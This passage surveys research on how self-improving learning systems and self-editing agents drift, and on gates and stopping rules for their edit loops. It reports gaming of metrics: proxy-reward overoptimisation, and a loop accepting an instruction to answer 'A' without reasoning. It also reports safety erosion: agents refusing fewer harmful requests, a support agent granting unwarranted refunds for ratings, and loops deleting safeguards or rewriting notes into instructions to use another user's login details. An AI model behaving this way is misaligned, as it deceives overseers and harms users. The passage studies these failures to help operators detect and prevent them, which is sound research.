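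In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking and double descent rarely matter in practice. Grokking appears mainly in small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the data grow, and ordinary regularisation usually removes double descent. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a trial that fits this view. After prolonged training, a language model answered about 98 per cent of familiar types of sums correctly, but its accuracy on a held-out type stayed at zero. Grokking shows that a long plateau can end in success, but it is a poor reason to expect success from a typical plateau. However, Jeffares and van der Schaar also cite work in which robustness to adversarial inputs and performance on unfamiliar kinds of data kept improving after ordinary validation scores had levelled off, so an operator who cares about those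 qualities has to measure them separately.

### Drops at a change of task

The curves so far come from networks trained on one fixed task. A self-improving system is more likely to face tasks that change over time, and learning a new task can damage its performance on old ones.

A common defence is experience replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. Researchers used to test such networks only at the end of each task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested after every weight update and found that accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply each time the task changed, then at least partly recovered. They called this the stability gap. In a sequence of five tasks, each with two handwritten digits, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to an average low of 73.0 per cent. When they tested only every 100 updates,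 the average low appeared to be 91.3 per cent.

The drop was larger when the tasks differed more. In another experiment, each new task rotated the digits further. As the rotation per task increased from 10 to 80 degrees, the average final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while the average lowest accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3 to 69.2 per cent.

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting each weight update into two parts:

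∇L = α∇L_new + (1 − α)∇L_old

The first part improves performance on the new task and the second protects the old ones. At the switch, the network already handles the stored examples well, so their loss is near its minimum and the protective part is close to zero. The new task therefore dominates the first updates. As these updates damage the old skills, the loss on the stored examples rises, the protective part grows, and the network relearns what it lost.

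Without replay there is no protective part, and the loss lasts. In the digit experiment, accuracy on earlier tasks ended 99.7 points lower than just after the network had learned them. This is catastrophic forgetting. One might expect the lasting damage to begin with a steeper fall, but the measurements do not support this:

| Benchmark | Largest drop within ten updates, with replay | Same, without replay |
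|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Split-MNIST) | 18.4 points | 86.1 points |
| Small photographs (Split-CIFAR10) | 71.1 points | 46.6 points |
| Larger photographs (Split-MiniImagenet) | 56.6 points | 28.4 points |

On both photograph benchmarks, networks trained with replay could partly recover, but they lost accuracy faster than networks trained without it. This may be because a network with replay has more old skill to lose at each switch. On the larger photographs, the network with replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9 per cent over all 20 tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent without replay. A rule that halted training on steep drops would therefore have stopped the better method sooner. The training set-up was more informative than the steepness of the drop, because it showed whether the network was still practising its old tasks.

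Stricter statistics would not prevent this false halt, because a betting test guards against chance declines and these declines are real. Checking only at the end of each task would prevent it, but would also miss periods when the system is briefly unfit for use. This is why De Lange and colleagues recommend frequent testing for safety-critical systems.

### The same gap in language models

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a slower version of this in language models. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on another 50 billion tokens of medical text. Its average accuracy on four medical tests fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and rose above its starting level. A rule that stopped training at the first lower score would have ended the run within the first tenth of the budget, leaving a model that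 did worse on the medical tests than the original.

The model's perplexity on medical encyclopedia articles, which measures how badly it predicts the text, fell steadily throughout training, which would have been a reason not to halt. Guo and colleagues think the model was gaining medical knowledge while temporarily losing some of its ability to follow instructions, and the tests require both. General common-sense scores fell and recovered in the same way, which supports this explanation.

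Changing the training procedure still worked better than waiting. Guo and colleagues' model recovered faster when they trained it several times over on a smaller, better selection of medical text, mixed with data like the original training data. Its medical score rose from 36.2 to 40.7 per cent with 40 per cent of the original budget. *STABLE* (2026) reduces the drop with a training method that pulls the weights back towards the previous solution whenever they move too far from it. Both results suggest that an operator who sees a drop should consider changing the procedure as well as halting or waiting.

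*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which the gap appeared even when the network kept all its old data and every task came from the same distribution. A self-improving system may therefore show a brief drop in performance whenever it starts on a new batch of experience.

Catastrophic forgetting also remains a problem in language models, according to *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026), but it is not inevitable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes it to drift on the kind of text the model first learned from. Replaying such text greatly reduced forgetting, and the model could write the replay text itself, so an operator doesn't need the original data. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and only one new task, and the method worked only if the model had enough spare capacity.

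### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, designed a test that isolates this loss. They trained a network to tell apart two categories of images at a time, such as cats and houses, drawn from a set of 1,000. After each pair, they tested the network on new images from the same two categories, then moved on to another pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

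The networks scored up to 88 per cent on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. With some settings, performance improved over many tasks before it declined.

In a second experiment, the network had to recognise five more categories at each stage, up to 100. The task became harder each time, so the raw score would have fallen even if the network could still learn as well as before. Dohare and colleagues therefore trained a new network from scratch at each stage for comparison. The continuing network was ahead at first, fell behind after 40 categories and ended 5 per cent less accurate. An operator could test a self-improving agent the same way, by checking whether the current version learns a new kind of task as quickly as the original did.

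The most severe case was a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though nothing in its surroundings had changed. After 20 million steps, it failed every episode. In another version, the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. With improved training methods, performance dropped at each change and then recovered, but with the standard method it kept getting worse after the first change. For a system that regularly meets new conditions, the levels it recovers to are therefore more informative than the drops.

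As the loss occurred, many of the network's units became dormant, the remaining activity became less varied, and the weights grew. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss by randomly resetting a small share of little-used units during training. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, these resets keep alternatives available that selection for immediate results would remove.

### Learning from generated text

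Model collapse begins when models that train on their own output lose rare patterns. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text the previous one had written. Later models produced increasingly distorted text.

The loss of rare patterns is a form of neutral drift and can happen without any fault in the model. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. Even if every model copies the frequencies perfectly, the chance that the next training set lacks the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Once the phrase is missing, no later generation can learn it. The loss would barely change the average score, since the phrase matters in so few cases.

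In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reply that the collapse happens because each generation's data replace the earlier data. It does not occur if the new data are added to the old, including the original human data. In a simple statistical model, they show that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when data are replaced, but stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-generation value when data accumulate. After ten generations, the error is ten times its first-generation value if data are replaced and about 1.55 times if they accumulate.

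An operator can therefore learn more from the rule for keeping data than from the early scores. The self-written replay text in *Forgetting in Language Models* is a different case, because it preserves the model's earlier knowledge while the model learns from new data, and it is not the only source of training data for a long series of later models.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

All the rules so far assume that the validation score measures what the operator wants. In reinforcement learning, the reward is often a proxy for the true goal, and a system that pursues the reward far enough may do worse on the goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

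Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used one reward model as the "gold standard" in place of human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold score followed these curves:

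- d(α − βd) when the system generated several answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest.
- d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the first curve peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, although the proxy's score is still rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) summarises these results as showing that the decline is milder with larger reward models and more training data. To use the curves to decide when to stop, an operator would need to measure true quality occasionally and estimate the constants from those measurements.

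Karwowski and colleagues looked for a stopping rule that needs no such measurements during the run. They represent each policy (a way of choosing actions) as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward each increase steadily in a fixed direction of their own through it. As long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and run along it, and the new direction may raise the proxy but lower the true reward.

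The operator must supply an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, a true reward within that limit could fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The rule is to stop at that point, which is when the proxy rises at less than sin θ times its maximum rate per unit of distance. With θ = 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so the operator stops when the proxy gains less than half as much per unit of distance as it could in an unrestricted direction.

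If the real angle is no larger than θ, the true reward never falls before the rule stops the run. If the gains per unit of change also shrink steadily, as they usually do in this kind of optimisation, the rule stops at the best point for the worst possible true reward. But if the real angle exceeds θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. Without a stopping rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. With the rule and a correct θ, it never fell, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. In the other 80.7 per cent of experiments there was no decline to prevent, so any reward lost there was due to a false halt. These proportions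 depend on how the researchers generated the rewards, so they can't be used to estimate how often language models suffer such declines. The rule makes most sense where a decline would be very harmful, because it is designed to miss no failures, even if that means many false halts.

Reinforcement learning can also raise a language model's score by narrowing the range of its answers, as in the study that Pu and colleagues cite. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks half the time, and after training it always solves the same 60 and never the rest. Its single-attempt score rises from 50 to 60 per cent. With eight attempts per task, however, the original model would solve 99.6 per cent and the trained one still only 60. A self-improving loop that generates several candidates and keeps the best would therefore find far fewer solutions after this training. Sampling several answers per task would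 expose the loss while the single-attempt score is still rising. The operator should count correct answers rather than different ones, since the models that Kong and colleagues describe learned to produce varied nonsense when rewarded for variety.

### Signs inside the network

Since a flat or falling score can precede either recovery or lasting damage, some researchers look for earlier signs in the network itself. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a 10- to 1,000-fold increase in a measure of how sharply the loss surface curves around the training path. In modular arithmetic, the increase began 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. That much warning would help an operator who is about to halt training, but not one who has to decide at step 1,000 whether to run another 100,000 steps.

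In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found signs that appear sooner. They distinguish a network's last layer, the readout, from the earlier layers, which turn each input into internal features. Test accuracy depends on both parts, so it can stay flat while the features improve. To examine the features alone, they train a new readout on them and record its accuracy. They also measure the critical dimension, which is lower when the features are better. It is roughly the smallest number of random dimensions in which the network's categories remain separable.

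In genuine grokking, the critical dimension fell gradually from the start. Measured on test examples, 5 to 50 per cent of the total fall came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and network. A reported case of grokking on handwritten digits showed a similar delay before test accuracy rose, but the features got worse during the plateau. Test accuracy eventually reached about 80 per cent, whereas a much older method reaches nearly 98 per cent on the same task. The run began with greatly enlarged weights and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The delay disappeared with ordinary settings.

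A rule based on the features would have stopped the digit run before its score recovered. This would have been a good decision, because restarting with ordinary settings gives a better result than waiting. The double descent that Chou and colleagues examined was similar. The features deteriorated as test accuracy fell, and the whole pattern disappeared when no labels were wrong. But they identified these signs in runs whose outcomes they already knew, so their study does not show how often a rule based on these signs would be wrong about a new run.

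Internal measurements may also be useful after a success. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) kept training networks long after they had generalised and found that test accuracy later dropped substantially. A statistic calculated from the weights alone was close to 2 when accuracy peaked and moved away from 2 as accuracy collapsed. An operator can calculate it without test questions, which makes it harder for the loop to use up a fresh test.

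The most direct check on damage that has already happened is to retrain a copy briefly on the lost skill. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites evidence that a model can stop giving the right answers without losing the underlying knowledge, and that models relearn a lost skill faster than other models learn it for the first time. It also cites a study in which the knowledge still accessible inside models predicted how well each would recover, but did not reliably predict which individual facts would return.

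## Experiments on self-editing agents: which changes to keep

A self-editing agent drifts one accepted change at a time, so an operator looking for the cause should start with the acceptance gate. The usual gate is greedy, meaning it keeps any change that raises the score. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often this gate accepts changes that bring no real improvement, as well as the drawbacks of stricter rules.

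### How luck accumulates

Suppose a candidate and the incumbent get different results on ten of 40 questions, and each difference is equally likely to favour either one. The candidate is no better than the incumbent, but it scores higher 38 per cent of the time. Over 30 such rounds, a greedy gate would accept about 11 worthless changes. A larger test doesn't solve this. With 100 differences in 400 questions, ties are rarer, so a worthless candidate scores higher 46 per cent of the time, though its lead is usually a smaller share of the questions.

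In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) compared repeated runs of an unchanged agent on batches of 40 tasks. In 40 per cent of comparisons, a greedy gate would have accepted the second run as an improvement on the first.

Each decision by the gate is in effect a statistical test, and a run makes many of them on the same questions. ZayxShawn compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one data set and keeps those that look significant. Many loops also try several candidates per round and keep the one with the highest score, which may be highest partly by luck. If four equally good candidates each have an independent measurement error of five points, the top scorer will look about five points better than it is. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, and Hu and Tang (2026) study it in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

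### A gate that requires eight net wins

PACE, the gate ZayxShawn proposes, gives the incumbent and the candidate the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It counts a question that only the candidate solves as a win and one that only the incumbent solves as a loss. If the candidate is no better, wins are no more likely than losses.

The gate then runs a betting test that stakes half the wealth on each result being a win, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. It accepts the candidate once the wealth reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false accept to 5 per cent. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so a candidate needs at least eight wins, or ten if it loses once. If the questions run out first, the gate rejects the candidate.

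ZayxShawn compared PACE with the greedy gate in two experiments on Qwen2.5 models, mainly using school mathematics problems. In the first, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was known to produce a large gain. The second was the churn experiment described earlier, in which no large gain was available and the agent's answers varied at random. Both experiments used 40 questions for the gate's decisions and 120 to check them.

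| Experiment | Model size | Changes accepted per run, greedy | Share of these that were false accepts | Change in accuracy, greedy | Changes accepted per run, PACE | Change in accuracy, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large gain | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| One large gain | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No real gain | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 |
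| No real gain | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
| No real gain | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, PACE accepted the real improvement in every run and nothing else. The 20-point advantage at 3 billion parameters is less certain, because there were only five runs and the greedy results varied widely. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions performed just as well in this experiment, so most of the benefit probably came from requiring strong evidence rather than from the betting. The betting test could stop early and used about 18 per cent fewer evaluations than the greedy gate.

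The 5 per cent guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 worthless candidates could still accept five of them on average. ZayxShawn tried correcting for the whole series of tests, but under a strict setting the correction missed the real improvement. Hu and Tang point out that even the guarantee for a single candidate fails if the loop picks the best of several candidates before testing it, or reuses questions from earlier rounds.

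### Whether stricter gates improve the whole run

Fewer false accepts do not necessarily produce a better final agent. Hu and Tang let Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions, with four proposals per round, and tested the results on 600 questions kept out of the loop. They wrote down their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main runs and ran each condition eight times. The loop's final score was higher than its accuracy on the held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the greedy gate used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

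None of the three stricter gates in these runs beat the greedy one overall. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by the type of answer they need, an ordinary paired significance test with 16 questions lost 7.4 points of improvement for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger. A gate calibrated on earlier runs finished 2.1 points behind the greedy gate on average (95 per cent interval −4.3 to 0.1). A gate that chose a candidate on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind. Hu and Tang tested PACE itself only on individual decisions, but they note that a set of 16 questions rarely produces eight net wins.

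They also failed to reproduce the damage that ZayxShawn had found. On the task where greedy loops had lost accuracy in their own exploratory runs, the new runs ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, well within the margin of error.

The greedy gate may have done well partly because these loops began with a one-sentence instruction, so the first rewrite often brought a large gain that a strict gate could miss. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting. Another possible reason is what Hu and Tang call lock-in. A version that won partly by luck has an inflated score on the reused questions, and later candidates have to beat that score, which makes the greedy gate stricter as the run goes on. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of lock-in.

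In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They kept SkillOpt's method of proposing edits but replaced its gate with a paired test and a limit on how many previously solved tasks an edit may break. Under this test, five wins and three losses are not enough, because chance alone would produce a result at least that good 36 per cent of the time. Across five benchmarks and four newer models, the stricter gate gave a higher final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. On a mathematics benchmark with DeepSeek-V4, edits that passed the ordinary gate broke 36.5 per cent of the tasks the agent could already solve, while those that passed the stricter gate broke none.

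The two studies may differ because a strict gate is more useful when the current agent is already good and most edits do harm. But the results for *SAGE* have no error bars and do not include the unedited agent's score. The improvement could therefore come mostly from rejecting bad edits, which a gate that rejected every edit would also do.

With either kind of gate, the operator needs a better measure of progress than the loop's own score. Hu and Tang scored the first and current versions on 64 questions that the loop never used. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of that size can still hide a gain of a few points, which would take several hundred questions to detect.

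### Real gains that the gate rejects

To measure how often a cautious test rejects a real improvement, So and colleagues repeatedly tested an edit that they knew raised success by 7.5 points. On batches of 40 tasks, a paired test at the 5 per cent level accepted the edit in 8 per cent of decisions, compared with 96 per cent for the greedy gate. A gain of 7.5 points is three tasks in 40, and the paired test requires at least five wins even if there are no losses. A larger edit, worth 27.5 points, passed the paired test 91 per cent of the time. In simulations, a betting test was stricter still, accepting the smaller edit in 2 per cent of cases.

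A strict gate can therefore make a productive run look exhausted. If every proposal were worth 7.5 points and had an 8 per cent chance of passing, the gate would reject the first five about two times in three. A stopping rule that counted rejections could then halt the run too early.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of a stall in the accepted score. Either the system rarely proposes good changes, or it proposes them but there is too little evidence for the gate to accept them. The score looks flat in both cases, so the operator has to examine the rejected candidates to tell which cause applies.

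Their definition of a good change has two parts. Let L be the change in the overall score that comes from tasks the agent used to fail, and D the average change, up or down, on tasks it used to solve. If the agent fails a share Z of its tasks, the overall gain is at least

L − (1 − Z)D.

For an agent that fails 40 per cent of its tasks, a change with L = 5 points and D = 5 points brings an overall gain of at least 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 points. The researchers set a minimum for L and a maximum for D, then use fresh tasks to estimate how often the system's proposals meet both, including proposals that the gate rejected. If few qualify, the system needs to generate better proposals. If many qualify but the gate accepts hardly any, the gate needs more evidence.

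Cai and colleagues tried this with an agent that solves data-science programming problems. Three methods of generating changes produced 96 proposals each. In repeated tests on fresh tasks, 26 to 39 per cent of the proposals met the target, depending on the method, but only two of the 288 passed the gate. The researchers examined three rejected candidates more closely and confirmed that one was an improvement of at least 5.6 points on the fresh tasks. Its estimated L at the gate was 14.6 points, but with only 48 tasks the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5.

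This is good evidence that a gate can reject a real improvement, but weaker evidence about how often it does so. The share of good proposals was very uncertain, with a range of 3 to 48 per cent for one method. The target also allowed D to reach 50 points, so a candidate could meet the target and still make the agent worse overall.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, the problem was more often a shortage of good proposals than too little testing. When they restarted a loop from an instruction that already worked well, only 5 per cent of the rewrites for TREC improved on it. A better proposer might help such a run, but more testing would not help much.

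Confirming an improvement also takes more testing as an agent approaches a perfect score. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement. Other things being equal, an agent at 99 per cent would then need at least ten times as many runs as one at 90 per cent. The validation method they analyse can need about 100 times as many tasks.

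### Safety losses outside the score

A gate that measures task success accurately can still accept a change that makes the agent less safe. After Shao and colleagues' coding agent learned from its own software repairs, it refused far fewer harmful requests, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

Shao and colleagues found a similar loss in an agent that optimised its workflow, the sequence of steps in which it uses its language model. After 20 rounds of optimisation on ordinary programming problems, the best workflow produced three answers independently and combined them. With this workflow, the agent refused 5.6 per cent of harmful requests, down from 36.3 per cent with the original. The step that combined the answers favoured detail, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could also be the most harmful, though nothing in the workflow looked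 dangerous. If this step improved the agent's programming, it would have passed a stricter programming test too.

The losses developed at different speeds. When two models trained themselves on problems they had written, their safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for much longer, then deteriorated suddenly around round 60. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. An operator could have seen the first decline as a trend but would have had no such warning of the second. The round number is approximate because the researchers tested the agent only every ten rounds, with ten queries each time.

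Another experiment tested agents that write their own software tools and reuse them later. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of test cases. This shows that reusing such tools is risky, but not that the agents became less safe over time, because the experiment included no comparison with agents that had saved no tools.

Simple repairs only partly restored the agents' refusal rates. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Adding a safety instruction to the optimised workflow raised its rate from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent.

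### Neutral drift and selection

So and colleagues studied how a gate loses safeguards, using two simulated settings. In one, an agent keeps notes that may include another user's login details, and it has four written safeguards against misusing them. In the other, an agent deletes old entries from a computer system and must not delete any still in use. The researchers ran 411 loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, every round included a proposal to delete one of the remaining safeguards, so these loops show how gates respond to deletions but not how often real systems propose them.

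Most of the safeguards overlapped. With DeepSeek as the agent, either of two safeguards alone prevented nearly all misuse of login details, so deleting one had almost no visible effect while the other remained. When a remaining safeguard hides a deletion's effect in this way, So and colleagues call the deletion masked. The gate's decision then depends almost entirely on how the deletion affects task success.

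That effect may be chance or a real gain. Let g be the average gain in success from a deletion, n the number of tasks in a batch, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between candidate and incumbent on one task. The researchers define

z = g√n / σ.

The chance of acceptance is then roughly Φ(z) for a greedy gate and Φ(z − 1.645) for a significance test at the 5 per cent level, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 0.5, this gives:

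| Real gain from the deletion | Tasks in the batch | Greedy gate accepts | Significance test accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | 50% | 5% |
| 5 points | 40 | 74% | 16% |
| 5 points | 160 | 90% | 35% |
| 5 points | 640 | 99% | 81% |

When z is near zero, safeguards disappear through neutral drift, and a significance test prevents most of the loss. When z is large, selection removes them because the agent solves more tasks without them. The test then accepts the deletion, as it is designed to, and a larger batch makes this more likely.

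The login experiment was a case of drift. The greedy gate accepted 48 per cent of the proposed deletions, while the paired test accepted 4 per cent. Within eight rounds, five of six greedy loops had reached a version that caused harm in more than 5 per cent of the risky tasks, compared with none of the six loops under the paired test. Each decision under the paired test still carries a small chance of error, which adds up over many rounds. The researchers project that 19 per cent of these loops would become unsafe by round 64, and 77 per cent by round 200.

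Selection was strong in the deletion setting when the agent had only three steps per task, because following the safeguards used up steps. DeepSeek solved 30 per cent of the ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100 per cent with none. Here the paired test failed to protect 7 of 12 loops, and the greedy gate failed to protect 11.

So and colleagues then gave the agent four steps, which made the safeguards free, and controlled the cost of one of them. This safeguard required the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting it, and on some tasks the owner never answered. The table gives the number of loops, out of six, that became unsafe under the paired test:

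| Success lost because of the safeguard | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks per batch | 120 tasks per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points | Not tested | 0 | 5 |
| 8.3 points | Not tested | 1 | 5 |
| 15.0 points | 0 | 6 | Not tested |

With larger batches, the gate accepted deletions of less burdensome safeguards, as the formula predicts. The figures for 120 tasks are less reliable because the batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks does not have this problem. An operator who enlarges the test to rescue a stalled run may therefore also make its safeguards easier to delete.

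### Protecting the safeguards

One remedy is to test each candidate for harm as well as success. In the login setting, So and colleagues added 120 harm tests for each new version, and none of the six loops became unsafe. But in five of them, losing one more safeguard could have made the final version unsafe. When the researchers gave these final versions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, it misused login details in 21 per cent of runs, compared with 0.4 per cent for versions from the paired test. Qwen3-30B relied on different safeguards than DeepSeek did, including some that the loops had deleted.

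A second remedy is to remove the remaining safeguards one at a time and accept the candidate only if it stays safe after each removal. This also kept all six loops safe and reduced misuse under the weaker model to 4 per cent. In the three-step deletion setting, however, it preserved safeguards that used up steps, and the final agents' task success rate was 35 points lower than that of agents from the greedy gate.

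Freezing the safety text, so that the loop cannot edit it, lost fewer points. In the deletion setting, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops safe and lowered the score by 5 points. But the operator has to know which rule matters, and text elsewhere can weaken a frozen rule. The researchers also ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, three times on the login setting. It left the rules about login details unchanged in all three final versions, but in two of them it rewrote the template for the notes into an instruction to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules and did no harm. Qwen3-30B misused login details in 2 of 40 runs with one version and 5 of 40 with the other, but in none of 80 with the original. Freezing the rules would not have prevented this, because GEPA had left them unchanged.

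## Experiments on self-editing agents: when to stop the run

Even with a perfect acceptance gate, a loop can keep proposing and rejecting bad edits until the budget runs out, so the operator also needs a rule for when to stop. The stopping rules that researchers tested in 2026 differ mainly in the signal they use: the gains of recent candidates, how far the run's best score is below what others have reached, or how much the system's output has changed.

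### Betting against further gains

Yin and colleagues turned the betting test for continued gains into a stopping rule, which needs only the results a gate already records. Each validation question multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(ε − X), where ε is the minimum worthwhile gain and X is the candidate's gain or loss on that question. Each round adds a new gambler with a wealth of 1, and the loop stops when any gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. The researchers set ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.05, so the threshold is 20.

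Suppose there are 200 questions and the stake λ is fixed at 0.4. In round 1, the candidate solves 20 more questions than the incumbent and loses none. After that, no candidate changes any outcome. Each unchanged question multiplies the wealth by 1.004, so each unchanged round multiplies it by 1.004²⁰⁰, or about 2.2:

| After round | Gambler who started in round 1 | Started in round 2 | Started in round 3 |
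|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | | |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 2.2 | |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 24.4 | 11.0 |

The loop stops in round 5, the fourth round without a change. The first gambler lost almost everything on the real improvement and would have needed many more rounds to recover.

The same figures determine which version to return. The richest gambler started in round 2, so the best estimate is that worthwhile improvement ended there. The operator returns the incumbent from just before that round, which was accepted in round 1, and discards any edits accepted during the stall. This makes sense with a greedy gate, which keeps accepting lucky edits after the real gains have ended.

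With only 24 questions, a round in which no outcomes change multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and the alarm takes 32 such rounds. Yet in a run on OfficeQA with 24 validation questions and a limit of 16 rounds, the alarm came in round 8. The stake adapts to earlier results, but even at its maximum of 0.5, an alarm without any changed outcomes would take 26 rounds, so the candidates must have been losing questions. At that stake, each lost question multiplies the wealth by about 1.5. The winning gambler started in round 5, so the candidates in rounds 5 to 8 must have lost at least seven questions between them.

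Rejected candidates can therefore make a run stop sooner. They don't harm the incumbent, but the stopping rule treats each one that breaks tasks as evidence that the run is finished. A loop that tries bold edits, most of which fail badly, will stop sooner than one whose edits have no effect, even if the bold loop is more likely to produce a large gain.

### What the early halts cost

Yin and colleagues compared each halted run with the same run continued to its full budget, which provides direct evidence about false halts. These are the results for SkillOpt with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

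| | SearchQA | GSM8K (school mathematics) | OfficeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round of the alarm, and budget | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 8 of 16 |
| Round after which the returned version was the incumbent | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Tokens saved | 91.6% | 89.8% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy on unseen questions, returned version | 82.4% | 97.4% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy on unseen questions, full run | 82.0% | 98.2% | 33.7% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | +0.43 (−1.10 to 1.96) | −0.80 (−1.91 to 0.31) | −1.16 (−8.72 to 6.39) |

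All three intervals include zero, but the one for OfficeQA is wide enough to include a loss of eight points. On GSM8K, the rule also lost 1.6 points with Qwen3-32B and 1.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither difference is significant alone, but the average loss over the three models is 1.2 points, with an interval of about 0.3 to 2.1 if the errors are independent, so stopping early probably lowered scores on GSM8K. However, the returned version lost nothing when GEPA replaced SkillOpt, and did 0.4 points better when the researchers halved the validation set. Many operators would accept a loss of about a point to save 84 to 93 per cent of the tokens. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between runs of the same loop.

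On SpreadsheetBench, validation accuracy rose from 37.5 to 70 per cent over 16 rounds. The score seemed to level off before round 11, but the rule correctly raised no alarm. This single run shows that the rule can tolerate an apparent plateau, but not how often it does.

In the run on multiple-choice mathematics, the alarm went off in round 8, eight rounds before the loop accepted the instruction to answer "A" without reasoning. The rule returned the version from round 1. The researchers acknowledge that it avoided the exploit only because the real gains had ended long before. If the loop had found the exploit in round 3, the rule would have counted it as progress and probably returned a version containing it.

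### A guarantee of twenty rounds

While candidates keep meeting the minimum gain, this detector's average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/δ, or 20 rounds. That is short for a budget of 40 rounds. If the average were exactly 20 and the times to a false alarm were roughly exponential, the detector would stop 86 per cent of healthy runs before round 40. The real average may be much longer, but the guarantee doesn't rule out an average of 20.

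Setting δ to 0.01 gives a stronger guarantee, with an average run length of at least 100 rounds, and by the same calculation at most about a third of healthy runs would end early. In these runs, this setting did not change the alarm round on SearchQA and delayed the alarm by one round on GSM8K. The minimum gain, ε, can affect the timing more. With δ still at 0.01, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.002 moved the SearchQA alarm from round 4 to round 10.

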